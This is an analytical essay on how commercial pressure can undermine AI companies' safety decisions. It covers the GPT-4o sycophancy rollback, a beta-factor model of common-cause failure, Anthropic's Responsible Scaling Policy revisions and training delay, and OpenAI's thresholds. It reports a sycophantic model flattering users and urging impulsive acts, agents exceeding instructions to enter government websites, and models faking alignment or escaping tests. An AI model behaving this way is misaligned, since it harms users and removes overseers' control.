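# Governance devices meant to shield AI safety decisions from commercial pressure

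## How commercial pressure can defeat several AI safeguards at once

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before and after release, and some tests reveal problems, such as a model helping with something it should refuse, getting out of a test environment, or behaving in a way nobody intended. A company makes a correction decision when it responds by pausing, delaying, restricting, retraining, rolling back or withdrawing the system. The people who make that decision usually stand to lose from it. Commercial pressure is the combined pressure to carry on that comes from revenue, investors, the value of staff shares and the fear of falling behind competitors.

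Since 2023, AI companies and governments have tried various ways to keep commercial pressure from influencing safety decisions. Companies have pledged in advance to pause, given a committee or trust some power over the business, and offered outside evaluators a place inside the company. Governments have sought legal powers to stop a model, and some people in the industry want rivals to slow down together. Each device needs to be assessed for whether it removes the commercial pressure that could make several safeguards fail at once, or whether that pressure can still influence the decision in another way.

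Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each runs its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds, in describing Anthropic, that directors must also balance the interests of the people the company's activities affect. This duty allows directors to accept an expensive delay for the sake of safety but doesn't require them to. Each company also publishes a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards the company must have in place.

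### An update that testers doubted and users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The fullest first-hand account of how OpenAI came to release it is the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is fairly frank about the decision.

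Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests on fixed datasets generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. But some of the hands-on testers, whose sessions the company calls "vibe checks", reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update because of those subjective reports alone, and launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it. The company later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

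OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less flattering account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version, and the rate of return had by then become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible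 for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

The rollback was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant giving up gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

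It is hard to say how far money drove the April decision. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't mention revenue, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that people returning to ChatGPT shows they find it useful, which is a fair point. A team with no revenue target might also have trusted a clear metric over a vague complaint. Whatever the motive, training and testing looked like two separate checks but shared a weakness, because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then counted users' approval of the resulting model as evidence for release, so users' liking for flattery helped to make the model sycophantic and then helped it pass the test.

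### Three safeguards that wait for the same people

Developers of more powerful systems can point to safeguards that seem much stronger than informal testing. A model can be controllable, meaning that it does not resist correction or shutdown. A company can scale in steps, training a somewhat more capable model and testing it before moving to a bigger one. A release can be reversible if the model runs on servers where the developer can restrict or withdraw it. These protections are technically separate, so a flaw in the shutdown mechanism need not disrupt the testing schedule.

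Each of these safeguards works only if someone decides to use it, though. Someone has to switch off the controllable model, notice a worrying result and refuse to scale further, or reverse the release. In each case the decision falls to the same managers, who read the same reports and face the same revenue forecast and the same competitor about to launch. If commercial pressure is strong enough to make them explain away one piece of bad news, it is probably strong enough to make them explain away the others.

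Reversible release shows the difficulty best because *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) examines it in detail. The paper describes how a developer can respond when a model already in use proves dangerous. The developer can block particular users, cap how often people may query the model, filter its outputs, forbid certain uses or shut it down. These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once somebody has published or stolen its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

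Even when a company still controls its model, O'Brien and his co-authors expect it to hesitate before withdrawing it. Pulling a model breaks the products that customers have built on it and damages the company's reputation. The company loses income during the outage, and some customers may leave for good. Customers may also sue if their contracts don't reserve a right to withdraw the model. A cautious company can't count on its competitors to be equally cautious, so it may bear these losses alone while a careless competitor picks up its customers. Long before any emergency, the prospect of these losses can lead a company to build inadequate tools for withdrawal or to set too high a bar for using them.

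Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest on companies that are growing fast and losing money, as many AI developers are. Such start-ups can stall and lose their investors if they fail to gain on competitors or to grow revenue as promised, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A long delay may therefore threaten their survival.

Customers can also delay a model's withdrawal, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI moved to shut the model off when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, and within days Altman said that paying subscribers could keep it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did not announce a new retirement date, 13 February, until January 2026, and explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). This was a product change rather than a correction decision, and giving people time to adjust is reasonable. Still, OpenAI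 had complete technical control over the model and took six months longer than planned to remove it from ChatGPT.

Companies do sometimes pause training or hold back models. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The following week it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic, whose shares had been trading for eleven days, postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Its shares then rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

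So stopping need not be expensive, and investors may even like it, which counts against the view that money always pushes towards release. But this evidence is limited. OpenAI announced its delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to answer for its models. Protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive rather than a response to any incident. One morning's share price after a six-week delay that the company timed itself is a poor guide to what a year's stop would cost with a rival about to launch.

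### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem. A plant may have three pumps where one would do, so that two can break down without harm. But if all three are in the same basement, one flood can disable them all. When a single cause makes several components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Risk studies of nuclear plants have found that these failures are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable.

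The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on it. Let *Q* be the probability that any one component fails. A share of that probability, β (the beta factor), comes from a cause that all the components have in common. The rest, 1 − β, comes from causes peculiar to each. With *n* components, the probability that every one of them fails is then approximately

βQ + (1 − βQ) × [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

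The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs and makes all *n* components fail. The second is the chance that it doesn't occur but all *n* components fail independently.

A shared cause of failure can make safeguards much more likely to fail together, as the following example shows. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured failure rates for the safeguards of AI companies. Suppose that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that β, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause, is 0.3. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons with probability 0.07. The probability that all three fail together is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07³, or about 3.0%. This is thirty times higher than in the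 independent case, even though each safeguard still fails about 10% of the time.

| Chance that all fail together (illustrative) | Independent | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards | 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Four safeguards | 0.01% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

A fourth safeguard would cut the risk tenfold if it were independent, but it would change almost nothing if it were subject to the same shared cause, which accounts for nearly all of the 3.0%. Eliminating every failure that affects only one safeguard would still leave a 3% risk. Reducing β from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the risk with three safeguards to about 1.1%. If commercial pressure is the shared cause, a company would therefore reduce the risk much more by taking that pressure off the decision than by adding another internal test or another committee answering to the same executives.

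The model is crude. It can overstate or understate the risk of joint failure, and nobody knows which error is larger. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that American nuclear risk assessments now mostly use finer models, the alpha factor and the multiple Greek letter. These can represent a cause that disables two pumps but not another. Commercial pressure may well behave like that. It might be strong enough to delay a withdrawal but too weak to stop a tester from writing down what she saw, in which case the 3.0% is too high. But β for a set of pumps stays more or less steady, while commercial pressure rises with the value of the AI model at stake, and the most valuable models tend to be the most capable. An average β would then understate the danger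 in the cases where a joint failure would do most harm.

### Cheap techniques that fail together

Safeguards can also fail together in alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from defence in depth, which means using several imperfect protections in the hope that at least one will hold. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten would fail in one case in ten, the same as for a single technique.

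To see where real techniques fall between those extremes, they checked seven of them against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions included sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to be aligned during training, and tasks for which judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Three cheap techniques shared almost all their weaknesses. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. The second replaces the human raters with an AI, and the third uses a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three rely on the same standard training pipeline, which explains much of the overlap.

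Most of these conditions are technical, but one is partly commercial. A developer may be unwilling or unable to accept what Dung and Mai call the safety tax, the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. They count this as a clear weakness of only two of the seven safeguards: "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs. In theory, these two have the fewest other weaknesses. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to adopt them, for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

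If Dung and Mai are right, commercial pressure does harm well before anyone faces a correction decision, because it pushes companies towards affordable techniques, which tend to fail together. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiment. It also covers only training techniques, so applying the reasoning to boards and executives is a further step. That step looks sound to the extent that the same few people make all the decisions.

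### Shared causes other than money

Misjudgement alone can defeat several safeguards as thoroughly as commercial pressure can. If the safeguards all rely on the same measurements, a gap in those measurements can make them all fail. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a committee of outsiders with no shares in the company might also have approved the update if it had seen the same test results and positive user data.

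Shared belief in a mission is harder to deal with because it is often sincere and sometimes correct. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities and warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He also writes that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes this would have a reason to continue even if they owned no shares. Trustees or committee members chosen for their commitment to the same mission may well have that reason too.

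Beliefs of this kind are also hard to separate from commercial motives. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that others compete with it on safety. On that view, commercial success is part of the safety plan, and a decision that sacrifices revenue can look like one that sacrifices influence over the industry. An outsider would have trouble telling whether concern for revenue or for influence determined the decision, and the person making it might too.

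National rivalry affects even governments, which have no quarterly revenue to protect. Amodei lists not sacrificing the United States' lead in AI among the merits of a coordinated slowdown. Governments care about that lead too, so an official with stop power (legal authority to halt a model against its developer's wishes) may hesitate to use it on a national champion. Removing financial incentives from a decision would therefore lower β, but not to zero. In the illustrative figures, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 is a considerable success, yet joint failure remains about ten times as likely as it would be with independent safeguards.

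### Five questions for judging a device

Stokel-Walker observes that people who oversee AI companies may have a legal right to intervene but not use it. The five questions below are about what would happen to the person holding that right when it needed to be used. One bad answer can cancel the benefit of several good ones. For example, a trustee who owns no shares and can't easily be removed is of little help if she learns only what management chooses to tell her.

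1. What does the decider lose by stopping? Shares and bonuses are the obvious losses. A position, a reputation or the goodwill of colleagues can weigh as much, and giving up equity removes none of these.

2. Who appoints, pays and removes the decider? Under OpenAI's safety framework an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Advisers in such a group who object are objecting to the person who runs the company that employs them.

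3. Who supplies the facts and defines the trigger? A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that should force a correction decision. For sycophancy in GPT-4o there was none, and the evidence that settled the matter was the product's own popularity. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. That improves the trigger and leaves the company in charge of deciding whether a launch has met it.

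4. Who can change or cancel the device? A rule that a company can rewrite when it becomes expensive protects people mainly while it is cheap. Anthropic published a pledge to pause in 2023 and dropped it in 2026.

5. Does it bind rivals? If it doesn't, a company that stops may simply hand its customers to one that hasn't, and the better the device works on its own company, the more that company stands to lose by it.

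## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

A company that expects commercial pressure to distort a future decision can try to make the decision early, while doing so still requires little sacrifice. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and nine months later it voluntarily delayed a training run.

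### The theory of tying one's own hands

If an AI company's pledge is to keep commercial pressure out of a decision, the people who enforce it need to be shielded from that pressure. The story of Ulysses shows how this can work. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, made this story the standard image of self-binding, in which someone who expects to choose badly removes the choice in advance. The arrangement worked because the sailors had wax in their ears and could not hear the song.

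The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how a commitment affects other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he showed that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, provided the other side can see it. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke has reason to believe it will fight. The enemy would learn very little if the army merely announced that it would never retreat.

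Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a sensible, well-meaning government can have trouble keeping its word. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people build anyway, its best option is to protect them, so it builds the dams. People foresee this and build. The government's original plan is no longer the best one once the houses are there, even though nobody has been weak-willed and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the usual remedy is a rule that the government can't easily change.

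An AI company that promises to pause if its models become dangerous has the same difficulty. The pause looks wise in advance, but by the time the company has a dangerous model, it has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be weeks behind. Its investors, staff and competitors can all predict that it will want to carry on.

A pledge therefore needs three things to bind a company. It needs a clear trigger, or the company can keep arguing that the moment has not arrived. It needs an enforcer outside the company who will not give in if the company asks to be released. And breaking or cancelling the pledge must leave the company worse off than keeping it would.

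Elster later became more doubtful about applying the Ulysses story to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that people who write constitutions often mean to bind others, not themselves. Anthropic's pledge was partly meant to bind others too. The company hoped that other developers would copy it and that such policies would become industry standards or shape the law. This partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) post announcing the policy's third version.

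### The promise and its exits

The original policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place whenever a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in once it knew more.

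In the 2023 text, Anthropic also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The pledge covered training as well as release, which made it stronger than a promise about products alone, because a company can misuse a model internally or have it stolen without releasing it.

Anthropic's board could change the pledge by amending the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees had no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also said it might substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

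Version 2.0, published in October 2024, contained an exception that was easier to invoke. Anthropic could lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. The promise to pause had therefore never been quite unconditional, though many people outside the company thought it was.

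The RSP met at most one of the three conditions that make a pledge binding, since its trigger looked reasonably clear on paper. But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the policy, and the company could cancel it with a board vote and a new document. The only penalty was damage to Anthropic's reputation. That can be serious for a company that recruits staff and wins customers by being careful, but Anthropic could choose when to incur it.

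### How the trigger softened

In its first year under the policy, Anthropic broke the policy's literal terms a few times and disclosed this. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, according to the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. The company judged the risk minimal in every case, which seems fair. It concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

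Other revisions changed the trigger. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance. From version 2.0, Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough below a threshold. It had good reasons for the change, since fixed tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. But an argument is easier to dispute than a test score, and Anthropic's own staff made this one. Version 2.0 also downgraded the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Reaching that threshold had automatically required stricter safeguards, but now it led to further evaluation and faster preparation.

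In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. That same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into operation for the first time. Anthropic explained that the biological threat came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats its safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. That explanation may well be right, but the theory of time inconsistency would also predict that a standard would be narrowed in the month it first applied.

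More precise triggers might not have helped much, because the science behind them was weak. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish the company has more powerful models. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, which counts in its favour, although it could also afford them.

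The policy also had a threshold for models able to do the work of junior AI researchers. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 removed

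Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day the company announced it. The old policy had committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its rivals from those the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

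Anthropic replaced the old requirement with public targets and reports. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, which Anthropic describes as targets for publicly grading itself rather than hard commitments. It can change these goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it failed to reach it. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In some cases, an outside reviewer must comment on the report.

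The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development can go ahead. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. Commercial pressure makes this argument attractive, so it is sensible to require approval from people further from the revenue. The safeguard depends on Anthropic admitting that the argument played a major part.

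The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It has since amended the policy four times. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the latest.

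Version 3.0 kept some obligation to delay, in an appendix about competitors. One promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic believes that it no longer has a significant lead, so a two-month lead would keep the promise in force for about two months.

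Anthropic also promises that if all the competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can show that they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying its own work if it has to. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises in the same appendix a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

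The appendix leaves a gap between these cases. If several companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so the appendix requires no delay. This is roughly the situation in which people worry most about a race, and in which Anthropic would lose the most by stopping.

### The argument over unilateral pauses

Anthropic defends the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, and that if the careful ones stop while the rest continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A careful company that stopped would also fall behind the frontier and lose the ability to do safety research there and to influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine in February 2026 that it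 wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic also said that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold mattered, that US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal action on AI safety was slow. It added that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to provide, citing a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have written easy definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5 and claimed to comply, but it decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy and that it was better to say openly that the pledge no longer held.

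Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended the new version in a personal post on the day it came out. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also accepted that Anthropic was partly responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself, when it had always been able to revise the policy.

Critics valued the policy largely for that impression. Days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The statement also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

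Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticizes the strategy behind the policy, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In this strategy, a leading company's good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Almost every time, he writes, those companies then take more interest in it. He also concedes that leading works better than following and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the recruiting effect real and usually good. But he thinks Anthropic's standard is still woefully inadequate, and that a company could improve others' practices from second place without speeding everyone towards superintelligence, meaning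 AI far more capable than people.

The collective action argument is a good objection to a promise to stop regardless of what others do, but a weaker explanation of what changed. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed. It also concedes in the policy that the feared situation, in which careful developers stop and careless ones race on, "has not yet arisen". The company did learn how poor the tests were, but it had foreseen the competition, and it removed the rule before following it could do much commercial harm.

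Anthropic has kept to the same position since. In June 2026 it said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). This may describe the incentives accurately, but it also makes competition, a form of commercial pressure, a stated reason for continuing. The old policy had at least tried to exclude such pressure.

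### A threshold met on expectation

The most important threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just doubling researchers' productivity.

In the autumn of 2026, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying that it had now met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the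 two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the difference (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

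Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Version 3.0 requires it to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and test its models systematically for bad tendencies. Its own testers must become better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It must also publish the results in Risk Reports that at least one disinterested outsider reviews. These duties are substantial, and Anthropic could find a reason to stop while carrying out some of them.

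The standard in the industry column is much higher at the same point. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a state-backed team nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic writes that it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Version 2.2 would have been stricter. It required at least ASL-4 security, meant to protect the weights from state-level thieves, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and Anthropic would have had to hold back training if it couldn't provide that security. It is uncertain whether the old pledge would have stopped anything in November 2026. The company might have met the standard or used the clause about competitors, but it would have had to do one or the other in public, just before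 selling shares.

The appendix on competitors might still apply. It requires a delay only if two conditions are met. The first is that the company is about to build a "highly capable" model, which is arguably true of a company that expects to double the pace of AI progress. The second is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, which would be hard to find if, as Amodei has said, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

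### The delay of 30 November

Twenty days after that filing, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, would begin in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also highlighted that phrase.

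Anthropic took other measures alongside the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It had also restricted one frontier model's use inside the company until it could test the model further.

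Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei described it as an experiment and said the period might get longer. He wants a law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

Smaller-scale research continues and will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote by Amodei quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Existing models stayed on sale, including the new ones Anthropic had released in September, October and November.

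The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following medians, from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
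| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

By this estimate, the step that made the headlines delays dangerous capabilities the least, because it happens once and leaves other research running, while a waiting period applies to each new model. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The figure also measures only the delay to dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of security work could be worth more than that delay if it prevents a theft, and moving more than 100 skilled people may matter more than either. The waiting period's benefit depends on Anthropic continuing an experiment that it is free to end.

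### Stopping without a rule

The delay counts against the most cynical view of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in October, Mowshowitz (2026) took the company's share prospectus to mean that it would not slow down on its own and planned to rely on self-improving AI, without which it expected to lose to its rivals. He estimated its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Commitments that large give a company strong reasons to keep going, but within weeks Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own.

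How much pressure it resisted is harder to judge. The morning's rise in Anthropic's shares had grown to 15.9% by the close, ABC News reported, so there is no sign that investors opposed the delay. Some of the pressure may have favoured it. Nolan notes that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington. A delay that pleases investors, critics and lawmakers is weak evidence of what the company would do if investors objected.

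Outsiders also have trouble telling what the delay consists of. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be moving on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. A third thought the staff moves made it more than a delay, and that it would be irrational for a company that believes it is safer than its rivals to go slower than everyone else. Readers of the essay can't settle the factual question, though outside evaluators working inside Anthropic may be able to.

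Anthropic also decides when to resume. The paragraph announcing the delay sets no measurable standard of security or alignment that would end it. Amodei makes a larger promise elsewhere in the essay, that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise depends on the people running the company reaching this belief despite all the reasons they have to believe otherwise.

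November was an easy test of the rule because the people in charge wanted to delay. January could be harder. If the security work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a stronger model, waiting longer would visibly hurt the company, and nothing in version 3.0 would clearly require it.

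## OpenAI's risk thresholds and the California law that enforces published frameworks

OpenAI still has on paper the kind of rule that Anthropic gave up. Its Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model that becomes dangerous enough, and an OpenAI model reached that threshold in August 2026. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has let the state penalise large AI developers that break their own published frameworks. Together, the framework and the law might provide the firm trigger and outside enforcer that Anthropic's pledge lacked.

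### Two levels of danger

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented one.

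| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
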